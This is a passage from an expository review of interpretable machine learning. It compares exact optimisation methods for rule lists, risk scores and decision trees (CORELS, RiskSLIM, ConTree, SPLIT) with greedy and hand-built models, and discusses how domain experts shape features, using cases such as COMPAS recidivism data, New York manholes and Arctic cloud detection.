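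- The same conditions in a different order capture the same people altogether, so CORELS keeps only the best order it has found.

Three data structures make this fast. A prefix tree stores the beginnings of lists still under consideration, along with their errors, so that CORELS only has to examine the cases that a new rule would affect. A queue determines which beginning to extend next. A symmetry-aware map records the best order for each set of conditions. According to *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), the order of the queue can change how quickly the search finishes but not the score of the list it finds. Even with the bounds, the worst-case running time is proportional to the number of training cases times the number of possible beginnings, which grows exponentially with the length of the list, according to *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022).

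Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. In most of the ten training runs, CORELS produced essentially this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
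3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy on new cases, and COMPAS, which has more than 130 questions, averaged 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test portions, about two points. Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

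The two methods also made similar errors. Both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black people than for white people, and both missed new charges more often for white people. The list is therefore no fairer by this measure, but it is easier to see how the disparity might arise, because the list uses only age, sex and prior offences. The Black people in the data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people).

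COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and for this comparison the researchers counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. The list was as accurate as COMPAS at that cut-off, but this doesn't show that it could replace the whole scale, because a judge might treat a 5 differently from a 10.

Eight other learning methods, including CART and random forests, were about as accurate as CORELS on these data, with no statistically significant differences. Exact search therefore did not improve accuracy here, but it proved that no list built from the candidate conditions has a better score on the training data at λ = 0.005, which a greedy method cannot do. If the optimal list had performed poorly, the researchers would have known that the problem was the conditions or the form of the model rather than the search.

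CORELS did better than a simplified model on New York police records of 325,800 people whom officers had frisked or searched on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Its short lists selected well under 25% of these stops and recovered at least 40% of the weapons. The simplified model, which other researchers had proposed, scored each stop on three conditions worth 3, 1 and 1 points. With a threshold of one point, it had to select more than 30% of the stops to recover as many weapons as the best list. With higher thresholds, it recovered less than 25% of the weapons.

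### What the search for rule lists costs

On the Florida data, CORELS found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that it was the best. The researchers estimate that it would need 36 seconds on a laptop to examine 28 million beginnings of lists. Checking every list of up to five rules would mean examining 25 billion, which would take nine hours and would not show whether a longer list was better. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. Faster computers also matter, since CORELS would have needed about two weeks in 1984, the year CART was published.

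Which bound matters most depends on the data. When Angelino and colleagues switched off the bound for identical people with different outcomes, the search on the Florida data ran for more than two hours and used about 250 gigabytes of memory without finishing. On a set of 29,595 New York stops, the same change made the search only about four times slower. The symmetry-aware map was essential on the New York data, where one run without it took more than two days.

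The importance of the first bound suggests that noise can make an exact search easier. With only 13 yes-or-no features, the Florida data contain many people with identical records but different outcomes. Any rule list must misclassify some of them, and CORELS can include these errors in its lower bound from the start, which brings the bound close to the best score. This works only if the features are few and coarse enough for records to match.

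Small models are also quicker to find. On the New York data, the search took 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04, where the best lists had two rules, and 70 seconds at λ = 0.01, where they had three. At λ = 0.0025, where the best lists had six to ten rules, it took 27 minutes.

CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but according to its developers, it may struggle to prove optimality when many relevant features are strongly correlated. Many different lists then perform almost equally well, and the bounds cannot easily separate them. So a large Rashomon set can make it harder to prove that a particular simple model is the best, even though it makes a good one more likely to exist.

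### Scoring systems with whole-number points

Scoring systems need a different algorithm, because the search has to choose points instead of conditions. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score, for example, to assess the risk of stroke. A panel of experts chose its points: one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%.

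Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed a method called RiskSLIM that chooses the points from data. It minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × number of features used,

and allows only whole-number coefficients within a range such as −5 to 5.

The logistic loss for one case is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If a patient has a stroke, a model that gave a risk of 80% has a loss of 0.22, and a model that gave 10% has a loss of 2.30. The misclassification rate is unsuitable here because, with a cut-off of 50%, it treats predicted risks of 51% and 99% alike. Doctors who act on the risk itself need it to match the observed frequency, a property called calibration.

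Minimising the logistic loss over a fixed set of features is easy when the coefficients don't have to be whole numbers. The whole-number restriction turns it into a search over 11^21 combinations of points, or about 7 × 10^21, for 20 features and a constant term. Practitioners often avoid this search by rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression, which can make the score worse. RiskSLIM searches for the best whole numbers directly, which is also NP-hard.

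It uses cutting planes, which replace the curved loss function with flat pieces. Imagine the loss as a bowl. A flat sheet that touches the bowl from below at one point is never above it. Several such sheets together form a rough copy of the bowl that lies on or below it everywhere. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the whole-number points that minimise the penalised score on the rough copy. Since the copy is never too high, its minimum is a lower bound on the best possible score.
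2. Calculate the true score for these points. The best true score so far is an upper bound.
3. Add a new sheet that touches the bowl at these points, which makes the copy more accurate.
4. Repeat until the bounds meet.

The algorithm uses the training data only to calculate the true loss and position the new sheet, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of cases. This held in tests with ten features and up to ten million cases.

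Extra features slow the search more than extra cases do. Each new sheet makes the whole-number problem in the first step harder. With 20 features and 50,000 simulated cases, the standard algorithm stalled on its 86th round and had found only a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin therefore combined the sheets with branch and bound. Their algorithm first allows fractions, which makes the problem easy. If the solution gives a feature 2.4 points, the algorithm splits the problem into one part where that feature gets at most 2 points and another where it gets at least 3. It adds a sheet only when it reaches a whole-number solution. On the same simulated data, a basic version came within 10% of the optimal value in nine minutes and found the optimum in just under four hours. Ustun and Rudin later added several techniques to speed up the algorithm, and report that it finds the optimum for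 many real datasets in minutes.

RiskSLIM also accepts direct requirements on the score. A hospital can require five to ten features, at most three age thresholds, or a predicted risk of at least 90% for a certain group of patients. If the best score that meets these requirements performs poorly, the certificate shows that they are too strict for this form of model on these data. When an analyst instead builds a score by rounding and manual adjustment, nobody can tell whether poor performance comes from the requirements or the method.

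### How far the cost has fallen for trees

The exact search for trees took longer to become practical, since there are many more trees than rule lists of the same depth. Babbar and colleagues reduced the cost in 2025 by giving up the guarantee of optimality. They first listed the near-optimal trees for six datasets and noticed that the questions near the leaves were more often the ones a greedy algorithm would have chosen. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly only near the root. For a tree of depth five, it does the following:

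1. It considers all combinations of questions for the top two levels, completes each tree greedily and scores the result.
2. It keeps the top two levels of the best tree.
3. It replaces each greedy subtree below them with the best possible subtree for the cases that arrive there.

A little lookahead is enough to solve the exclusive-or problem. When SPLIT tries A at the top, the greedy completion splits both sides on B, and the error falls to zero.

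At depth five, the worst-case work of a full search grows with the fifth power of the number of features, while SPLIT's grows with the third power. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the work by 32 for a full search and by 8 for SPLIT. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead to choose the top question, then repeats the procedure on each side. Its work quadruples when the number of features doubles.

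Babbar and colleagues tested both versions on nine datasets with between 2,643 and 581,012 cases, which they converted into 39 to 99 yes-or-no features. GOSDT, a leading exact algorithm, took about 1,000 seconds to build a tree for predicting bicycle rentals in Washington, while SPLIT took about ten and LicketySPLIT about one. The trees were almost equally good, and in some settings even LicketySPLIT came within 0.001 of the best possible score. The speed-up was often more than a hundredfold, but there was none for very small trees because every method finished in about a second.

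The same shortcut speeds up the calculation of a whole Rashomon set, which would let an analyst choose among many good trees. It cut the time for repeated calculations on the bicycle data from four hours to just over three minutes. But the result is approximate. On two of six datasets, only 53% and 60% of the trees it returned belonged to the set, although almost all the others missed it by no more than 0.01.

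SPLIT, like most exact algorithms, needs yes-or-no features. Someone has to turn a continuous quantity such as blood pressure into questions such as "is it above 140?", and the search considers only those thresholds. Allowing every possible threshold produces a very large number of questions, such as 211,343 for a dataset of 13,611 dried beans with 16 measurements each.

*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) introduces ConTree, an algorithm that searches all the thresholds without testing each one. It sorts the cases by each feature. Suppose the cases are patients, the best tree so far makes 100 errors, and the best tree that starts by splitting at age 40 makes 130. Moving the threshold past one patient can reduce the errors by at most one. A threshold that moves 30 patients or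 fewer to the other side therefore cannot bring the total below 100, so ConTree skips all such thresholds. It uses two similar rules to discard whole ranges of values.

The researchers ran ConTree on 16 public datasets with 3 to 27 features and 720 to 196,045 training cases, and limited each run to four hours.

| Maximum depth | Datasets solved, out of 16 | Longest time for a solved dataset |
|---|---|---|
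| 2 | 16 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 16 | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 3.4 hours |
| 5 | 8 | 1 hour |
| 6 | 7 | 8 minutes |

At depth three, ConTree was on average 63 times faster than Quant-BnB, the best earlier algorithm for continuous features. It also used much less memory, needing seven megabytes on a dataset of steel-plate faults for which Quant-BnB needed about 25 gigabytes.

The datasets that ConTree solved at depths five and six were mostly easy to classify. In each, the best tree classified at least 95% of the training cases correctly, and at depth six it was usually perfect or nearly so. The unsolved datasets include noisier problems. On one of these, telling from brain waves whether a person's eyes are open, the best depth-five tree ConTree found was right 75.5% of the time. Simple models are most likely to be competitive on noisy problems, so exact search is slow on some of the problems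 where it would be most useful. CORELS could exploit noise because many people in its data had identical records, but cases with continuous measurements are rarely identical.

An unfinished search can also return a poor tree. After four hours on the bean data, the depth-six search had found a tree with only 73.7% training accuracy. The depth-five search had found one with 92.4%, which would also have been a valid answer at depth six. Accepting a small loss of accuracy often shortens the search. When the researchers let ConTree's depth-four search stop once it had proved that its tree was within one percentage point of the best, it finished in just over three minutes on a pulsar dataset that had previously taken it past the four-hour limit. It still exceeded the limit on the brain-wave data.

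Searching over every threshold improved accuracy only slightly. At depth three, ConTree was about five points more accurate than CART on new cases, but only 0.7 points more accurate than an optimal tree built from ten candidate thresholds per feature. Babbar and colleagues likewise found that SPLIT's training score was almost the same with 40 to 60 well-chosen thresholds as with all of them. For most purposes, then, an analyst can save a great deal of time by using a limited set of thresholds.

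### Who needs the expertise

The people who write the solver do most of the difficult work. They have to prove that each bound is valid and design data structures that make it fast to apply. They do this only once, and others can then use the solver without understanding how it works. ConTree and RiskSLIM are available as Python packages, and CORELS has a web page where anyone can upload a table and run the algorithm. If Rudin's concession about computational effort meant that every organisation needs an expert in optimisation, it no longer holds for small trees, rule lists and scores on ordinary tables.

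The user still has to make decisions that affect the result. The Florida data originally divided people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Angelino and colleagues replaced these with five groups that divided young people more finely. Two of the three rules in the final list depend on the new groups, so no search using the old ones could have found them. The user must also choose λ or a maximum size, and check whether the search finished or ran out of time.

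A user with an unusual requirement may again need help from the solver's author. The bounds in CORELS are valid only for its own objective, so anyone who wants to add a fairness constraint has to revise the mathematics and the code. Even requiring risk to fall from each rule to the next invalidates some of its basic bounds, and Chen and Rudin had to develop a separate algorithm for it. RiskSLIM is more flexible because it passes the constraints to a general-purpose solver, so a user who can write a requirement as a formula can often add it without designing a new algorithm.

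## How well quick fitting methods do

Most people who want a small model care about how well it predicts and don't need proof that it is the best of its kind. Several methods produce such a model within seconds, and one can be done almost entirely by hand. If these models are nearly as accurate as those found by exact search, analysts can avoid most of the computational effort that Rudin conceded interpretable models can require.

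### Rules and scores that need little fitting

The simplest method bases every prediction on a single feature. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested a program called 1R, which works as follows:

1. Divide each continuous feature into intervals. Every interval except the last must usually contain more than six training cases of the same class, so that the program doesn't cut the range into slivers that fit the data by chance.
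2. For each feature, write a rule that predicts the most common class at each value or interval.
3. Keep the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program for growing trees greedily, on 16 datasets. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, but two datasets account for much of the gap. On a chess endgame, 1R was right 67.6% of the time and C4 99.2%. On soybean diseases, the figures were 81.0% and 97.5%. On the other 14, 1R was only 3.1 points behind on average. C4's trees were more than six questions deep on average, but classifying a typical case took only 2.3 questions, so the extra questions often added little.

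No one-feature rule works well on the chess data. Even when Holte used the test data to pick the best feature, accuracy reached only 69.2%. On some other datasets, 1R did worse than its small gap to C4 suggests. On the breast cancer data, it was about three points behind C4, but it was less accurate than predicting the more common outcome for everyone (68.7% against 70.3%). On thyroid disease, 1R was 97.2% accurate and C4 was 99.1% accurate, which means 1R made about three times as many errors.

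Equal-weight models use several features without estimating how much each matters. An expert chooses the features and decides whether each raises or lowers the outcome. The analyst standardises each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts features such as test scores and grades on the same scale. The prediction is the sum of the standardised features that raise the outcome minus the sum of those that lower it.

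*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The features were entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Their equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. The correlation was 0.38 for a regression fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, although only 23 students could be used for that last comparison.

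Dawes lists four comparisons between equal weights and regression on new cases, and equal weights won three. Two of those wins come from the same 90 students at the University of Illinois, so counting them once leaves two wins and one loss. The loss was on 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each, where equal weights had a correlation of 0.34 with the diagnosis and regression had 0.46. Sample size probably explains the difference. According to Dawes, a regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per feature before its weights do better than equal ones. The Illinois data had nine cases per feature and the psychiatric data had 78.

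Equal weights work because the exact weights matter less than people expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Getting a sign wrong does far more damage, so the method saves computation but depends entirely on the expert to supply the right signs. A single well-chosen feature can even make weights unnecessary. In one study that Dawes cites, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.

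Analysts with more data can estimate rough weights. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a recipe called select, regress and round:

1. Select a few features by adding them to a regression one at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the selected features.
3. Rescale the coefficients so that the largest equals a small whole number such as 3, and round the rest.

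Suppose the regression for the clinic gives coefficients of 1.3 for a missed appointment in the past year, 0.7 for booking more than 14 days ahead and 0.4 for being under 25. Rescaling turns them into 3, 1.6 and 0.9, which round to scores of 3, 2 and 1 points. Anyone with basic statistical software can do this in minutes.

Jung and colleagues applied the recipe to judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The resulting rules did better than the judges and about as well as random forests that used every available feature. The comparison with the judges relies on estimates, since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers also tried the recipe on 22 datasets from other fields, where the simple rules again did about as well as complex models.

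The recipe can only be as good as the logistic regression it starts from. In medicine, logistic regression is usually good enough. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared it with machine learning for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning was ahead on average only in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, by a margin that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

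The review doesn't show that short scores match the best black boxes. It counted single classification trees as machine learning, alongside forests and neural networks, and including the single trees may have lowered machine learning's average performance. The typical study had about 1,250 patients, too few for a complex method to show much advantage, and 19 candidate predictors, more than most bedside scores use.

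### Greedy trees and boosted curves

CART needs a way to judge a question before it knows what the later questions will be. It uses Gini impurity, which for a group of n cases is

n × (1 − p² − q²),

where p and q are the shares of the two classes. The impurity is zero when all the cases belong to one class.

Suppose 30 out of 100 patients miss their appointments, and a question splits the patients into two groups of 50, with 10 and 20 misses. Most patients in both groups attend, so the best prediction is still "attend" for everyone, and the number of errors stays at 30. But the impurity falls from 42 to 16 + 24 = 40, so CART treats the split as an improvement. CART tries every feature and threshold, picks the question that lowers the impurity most, and repeats this within each group. It then prunes the branches that improve the tree too little for their size, usually with a penalty chosen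 by cross-validation.

Only greedy methods need impurity as a substitute for accuracy. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) trained trees of depth four on 109 datasets, using several measures of impurity. Greedy trees predicted new cases significantly better when trained to minimise impurity than when trained to minimise errors directly. Optimal trees predicted better when trained to minimise errors directly.

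Boosting fits an additive model by many small corrections:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, such as the average risk.
2. Fit a tiny tree that uses only age to the errors that remain, and add a small fraction of it to the model.
3. Do the same for waiting time and every other feature in turn, then go back to age and repeat the cycle, often thousands of times.
4. Add up all the trees that use age to get a single curve for age, and do the same for each of the other features.

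This is also greedy, because it never revises a tree it has added. But each step is so small that later trees can correct earlier ones, whereas a bad question at the top of a CART tree affects everything below it. Microsoft's explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*, is a popular version that can also include selected pairs of features. On the five datasets they tested, its accuracy was close to that of forests and ordinary boosted trees. Boosting does not keep the model short, though. A table with 40 features produces about 40 curves, each easy to read, and someone who wants only five has to select the features separately.

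### Greedy and optimal trees compared

Trees offer the best evidence on what exact search adds, because researchers can fit the same form of model with either greedy or exact search. In 1995, Murthy and Salzberg had no algorithm fast enough to find optimal trees on realistic data, so they generated small artificial datasets from their own trees and checked how closely greedy learning recovered those trees. As van der Linden and colleagues summarise the results, the greedy trees were about one standard deviation larger than the true ones, and their longest paths were about twice as long. However, the average number of questions per case was close to the true number, and accuracy hardly fell for larger trees as long as the amount of data grew too.

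Later studies disagreed. Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) found that their optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART's at the same depth, up to depth four, but Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021) often found CART more accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the depth limits. In the 2021 study, CART could grow trees up to 30 questions deep, while one of the optimal methods stopped at depth four and the other produced trees that averaged at most 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

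Their own comparison, the largest so far, covers 109 two-class datasets of 250 to 88,588 cases. They tuned the size of both the optimal trees and CART's trees by cross-validation. At depths three, four and five, the optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 points on average. Without a depth limit, CART's trees were slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but five times as large.

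These experiments allowed about ten thresholds per continuous feature. With every threshold allowed, the lead on the 92 datasets where the search finished within a day was 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four, and it was not statistically significant in a test based on rankings. Brita and colleagues found a much larger lead of five points at depth three, possibly because some of their datasets have many classes. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so it has little room for a poorly chosen split when there are seven classes.

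The difference persisted even with plenty of data, though some researchers had expected it to disappear. On artificial data generated from trees with eight leaves, both methods eventually classified every new case correctly, but CART needed 11 leaves to do so. When limited to a depth of four, one more than the true trees needed, CART reached only 98% accuracy, however much data it was given. On a real dataset about electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. CART did better when the boundary between the classes was a straight line that depended on several features. A small tree that tests one feature at a time can't approximate such a line well, but CART was free to grow a large one.

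*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) compares the methods by accuracy and size together and introduces a method called TREVIS. For each dataset, TREVIS generates 20,000 random trees of depth one to five and trains a transformer to convert each tree into a list of 60 numbers and back. A second, smaller network learns to predict a tree's quality from these numbers, where quality depends on both performance and the number of leaves. TREVIS then starts from 50,000 random lists, adjusts each to raise its predicted quality, converts the 500 most promising lists into trees and keeps the best.

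The researchers tested it on 18 datasets against CART and several exact algorithms, all with a maximum depth of five, and gave the exact algorithms a time limit of one hour. They scored the models by weighted F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of each class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

| Method | Average score | Average number of leaves |
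|---|---|---|
| CART (greedy) | 0.832 | 11.9 |
| GOSDT (exact, with a penalty per leaf) | 0.841 | 11.1 |
| DL8.5 (exact, no penalty per leaf) | 0.851 | 19.4 |
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 8.9 |

All results in the table use the same reduced set of thresholds. TREVIS has the best balance between score and number of leaves on the researchers' plot. On average, CART took about a hundredth of a second per dataset, TREVIS about eight minutes and GOSDT about 16 minutes.

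CART's lower average comes from a single dataset of 1,000 German credit records, where it scored 0.580 and the other three methods scored between 0.749 and 0.774. On the remaining 17 datasets, CART averaged 0.847, against 0.846 for both GOSDT and TREVIS. DL8.5 scored slightly higher, at 0.855, but its trees were much larger. TREVIS's savings in size are more consistent, since it still used about a quarter fewer leaves than CART.

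Van der Linden and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored trees by balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal importance. At depth five, CART ranked slightly better across the datasets, but optimal trees scored 0.9 points higher on average because they did much better on a few. Greedy learning therefore seems to lose little accuracy on most datasets but a lot on some. Someone with only one dataset cannot tell from a CART tree whether the loss is small or large.

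### What Rudin objects to in quick methods

One of Rudin's objections is that when a greedy tree performs poorly, analysts can't tell whether the algorithm or the constraints caused it, as with scores they round by hand. Suppose a CART tree with eight leaves is right 70% of the time and a random forest 78%. The analyst can't tell from these figures whether to add leaves, collect better features or give up on interpretable models. If an exact search proves that no tree with eight leaves exceeds 71% on the training data, the analyst knows that a better algorithm would barely help.

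The objection is weaker when a quick method finds a model close to the forest, because an exact search can then improve accuracy only a little. It also doesn't apply to very small classes of models. 1R tries every feature, so it finds the best one-feature rule, apart from the way it chooses intervals. Holte recommended starting with such a class and enlarging it only when the results were unsatisfactory. If a one-feature rule isn't accurate enough, the analyst knows the problem needs more features.

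Rudin also objects that greedy trees can be much larger than necessary, and might use 200 conditions where five would do. In theory there is no limit to how much larger they can be. The measured differences are usually smaller. Unrestricted CART trees were larger by a factor of five on average, and by a factor of more than twelve on the electricity data. The differences shrink further when the analyst limits the depth. In the comparison by Fidone and colleagues, CART trees were less than 10% larger than GOSDT's. An analyst can easily stop CART from producing an unreadable tree, but this usually lowers accuracy by a point or two.

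She objects that rounding tends to produce inaccurate scores. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 3 and six others have 0.4 each. Rounding keeps the 3 and removes the other six, although together they add 2.4 for a patient who has all of them. RiskSLIM avoids this by choosing all the points jointly, so it can give one weak feature a full point to make up for dropping another. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that rounding often does little harm when a score has only a few features of similar strength. Neither side's evidence settles how common that is.

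Manual adjustment can also take longer than an exact search. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables, trying to build a score, before RiskSLIM helped him.

Rudin does not assume that a longer search always produces a better model. She notes that the company Interpretable AI built decision trees with integer programming, a general technique for optimising over whole numbers. In results reported in 2017, she adds, CART often matched or beat those trees. Part of the reason may be that some searches ran out of time. Bertsimas and Dunn, who published their integer-programming method that year, suspected that it had not found the best possible trees of depth three and four.

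### When exact search is worth its cost

Exact search improves accuracy most when the model has to be very small. As the permitted size grows, greedy and optimal trees approach the same accuracy, so CART is good enough if a tree with a hundred leaves is acceptable. If the tree has to fit on a card, the choice of each question matters. At depth four, the optimal tree's lead of 1.6 percentage points means 1,600 fewer errors in 100,000 decisions, and the search only has to be run once.

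The number of features determines whether the search is practical. Rudin writes that analysts can now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Tests by van der Linden and colleagues support this when there are few yes-or-no features. With 100,000 cases and a maximum depth of four, their solver took minutes for 250 features but more than two hours for 300. With a million cases, the practical limit was about 150 features. Tuning multiplies these times, because trying ten tree sizes with five-fold cross-validation takes 50 searches. Tuning is important on small datasets, where untuned optimal trees overfitted more than greedy ones.

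With tuning, exact search does better than CART when outcomes are noisy. When the researchers flipped some of the labels in artificial data, optimal trees were more accurate than CART's at every level of noise, and unrestricted CART grew much larger trees that fitted the errors. Noise can slow the exact search when the features are continuous, so it helps to limit the thresholds first.

Exact search is also useful when the goal isn't just accuracy. A hospital may consider a missed diagnosis ten times as bad as a false alarm, or a lender may have to treat two groups alike. Greedy methods need a substitute measure for each such goal, just as they use impurity in place of accuracy. Researchers have proposed many measures for errors of unequal severity but have found none that is clearly best, and a set of measures designed for fairness brought no significant improvement. An exact algorithm that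 supports the goal can optimise it directly.

In the remaining cases, it makes sense to start with a quick method. If a CART tree or a rounded score is small and about as accurate as a forest, an exact search can add little except a proof that the model is optimal. With 60 cases and ten plausible predictors, there is too little data even for an ordinary regression, and Dawes's equal weights will probably do better than anything an algorithm could fit.

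## What domain experts contribute

Rudin named two jobs for domain experts: building meaningful features and deciding what "interpretable" means for the people who will use the model. Any fitting algorithm, greedy or exact, will fit misleading patterns in the data as readily as real ones, so experts can also help by setting constraints in advance (for instance, that predicted risk may only rise with a certain measurement) and by checking the fitted model for errors.

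Rudin concedes that building interpretable models requires domain expertise. But black boxes need some of the same expert work, so only the additional work is due to interpretability.

### Building features from messy records

Every year, a few manholes in New York catch fire, explode or smoke, usually because the insulation on old low-voltage cables has broken down. The city's power company, Con Edison, wanted to know which of its tens of thousands of manholes to repair first. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team from Con Edison and Columbia University turned the company's records into features.

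The cable records came from the accounting department and the manhole locations from another source. At first, the team could match only half of the cables to manholes. After correcting spellings, allowing for mistakes in the codes for city blocks and taking into account the limited length of cables, it could match about three quarters. About 5% of the matched cables were then too long to be real, so the team checked the matches again. The incident reports were dispatchers' hurried notes, which spelled "service box" in at least 38 ways.

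Solving some of the problems required knowledge of the company. Each report had a code for the type of trouble, but the codes often disagreed with experts' judgements of how serious the incident was. The team therefore looked for clues in the text, such as mentions of cable sizes, which suggest that a crew had to replace a cable. It also had to exclude the number of neutral cables (ground wires) in each manhole. Con Edison often added neutral cables after a serious incident, and the records showed only the current cables, so a high number was a sign of a past incident and did not necessarily predict another.

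The experts were not always right. They expected predictions for the next 60 days to be useful, but insulation can take months or years to fail, and the team could not predict incidents over such a short period, so it switched to predicting a whole year.

The team tested the resulting model on the Bronx, using events from 2009 that were not in its database. The 10% of manholes that the model ranked most dangerous included eight of the 18 that had a serious incident that year. A random 10% would have included about two. Eighteen is a small sample, but many of the company's engineers had doubted that anyone could predict these incidents.

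The choice of algorithm made little difference. Rudin recalls that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues conclude that any reasonable algorithm works well with well-constructed features, and that none works with bad ones. Building a black box would therefore have taken almost all of the same preparation.

Rudin adds that the readable model itself improved the data. Her team could discuss a logistic regression with the engineers, whose comments exposed faults in the dataset and helped refine the problem. The team also built a tool that produced a "report card" on any manhole, showing the manhole's data and the reasons for its rank. Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009) report in *Report cards for manholes* that the tool helped them eliminate outliers and features that only seemed predictive. Since the report cards showed engineers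 the records as well as the model's reasoning, some of the benefit may have come from the records alone. Only a parallel project with the same engineers and a black-box model could separate the two effects.

### Features that make a simple rule sufficient

Climate researchers need to know how much of the Arctic clouds cover, but clouds look much like snow and ice from above and have similar temperatures. In *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies* (2008), Shi, Yu and colleagues solved much of this problem with three features. They used images from MISR, a satellite instrument whose nine cameras view the same place from different angles, and looked for cloud-free ground rather than for clouds.

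Their first feature is the correlation between the view from directly above and views from an angle, calculated over squares 2.2 kilometres wide. High correlation suggests clear ground, because the processing software aligns the images at ground level. A crack in the ice appears at the same point in each image, while a cloud high above the ground appears to shift.

Correlation fails on very smooth surfaces, such as frozen rivers, because they have no pattern to match. The second feature therefore measures how much the brightness varies within the square. Low clouds are also a problem, because they hardly shift between images. However, they scatter more light forwards than snow does, so the third feature compares the brightness seen by a forward-looking camera with the brightness from directly above:

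(forward − above) / (forward + above).

In an invented example, a cloud with brightness 130 from the forward angle and 100 from above scores 30/230 = 0.13. Snow with values of 104 and 100 scores only 0.02.

With these features, a short rule list is enough to classify each point:

1. If the brightness hardly varies (a standard deviation below 2), the point is clear.
2. Otherwise, if the correlation is above 0.75 and the angle score is below a threshold, the point is clear.
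3. Otherwise, the point is cloudy.

The first two thresholds are fixed. The algorithm sets the third separately for each scene, without anyone having to label the scene. It fits two bell curves to the angle scores, one for clear points and one for cloudy ones, and uses the low point between them as the threshold.

The rule agreed with an expert's labels on 92% of about five million points. Two existing algorithms for the same instrument were 80% and 83% accurate, and could classify only 27% and 70% of the points. *Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle and Hyperspectral Satellite Images* (Yu, 2007), a set of slides on the project, compares the rule with more complicated classifiers on one image. The rule was 94.0% accurate. Of two classifiers trained on the rule's output, one with a simple curved boundary was 95.9% accurate and a support vector machine was 96.2% accurate. The support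 vector machine was much slower than the simpler classifier and only 0.3 percentage points more accurate.

A broader comparison suggests that the features mattered less for accuracy than these figures imply. In *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data* (2007), Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues trained the same type of curved classifier on half of the expert's labels for partly cloudy scenes and tested it on the other half. It was 88.5% accurate with the three features and 87.5% with five raw brightness values. When they trained it without the expert's labels, on points where two automatic methods agreed, the gap grew from one point to almost three (88.1% against 85.2%).

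According to Yu's slides, the features are still valuable because those of clear and cloudy points stay much the same from one orbit to the next, while the raw brightness values change. A classifier trained on raw values from one orbit therefore does poorly on another. The test with expert labels could not reveal this weakness, because its training and test points came from the same scenes. Experts cannot label every new scene, so an operational system needs features that remain stable.

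The instrument made a larger difference than the features. MODIS, another instrument on the same satellite, measures more wavelengths. With six raw measurements from MODIS and the expert's labels, the same classifier was 96.4% accurate, slightly better than with six features derived from MODIS data. But scientists had already selected the six raw measurements from 36 channels, so even the raw data depended on expertise.

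Shi and colleagues acknowledge that all these figures are probably too high for whole scenes, because the expert did not label the edges of clear and cloudy areas. In a few places, the rule's accuracy fell to about 70%. It classified clear ground as cloudy where the images were poorly aligned, and it can mistake a very smooth cloud for smooth ice.

### Spotting a false lesson about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One system learned rules from the data, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment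 was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients.

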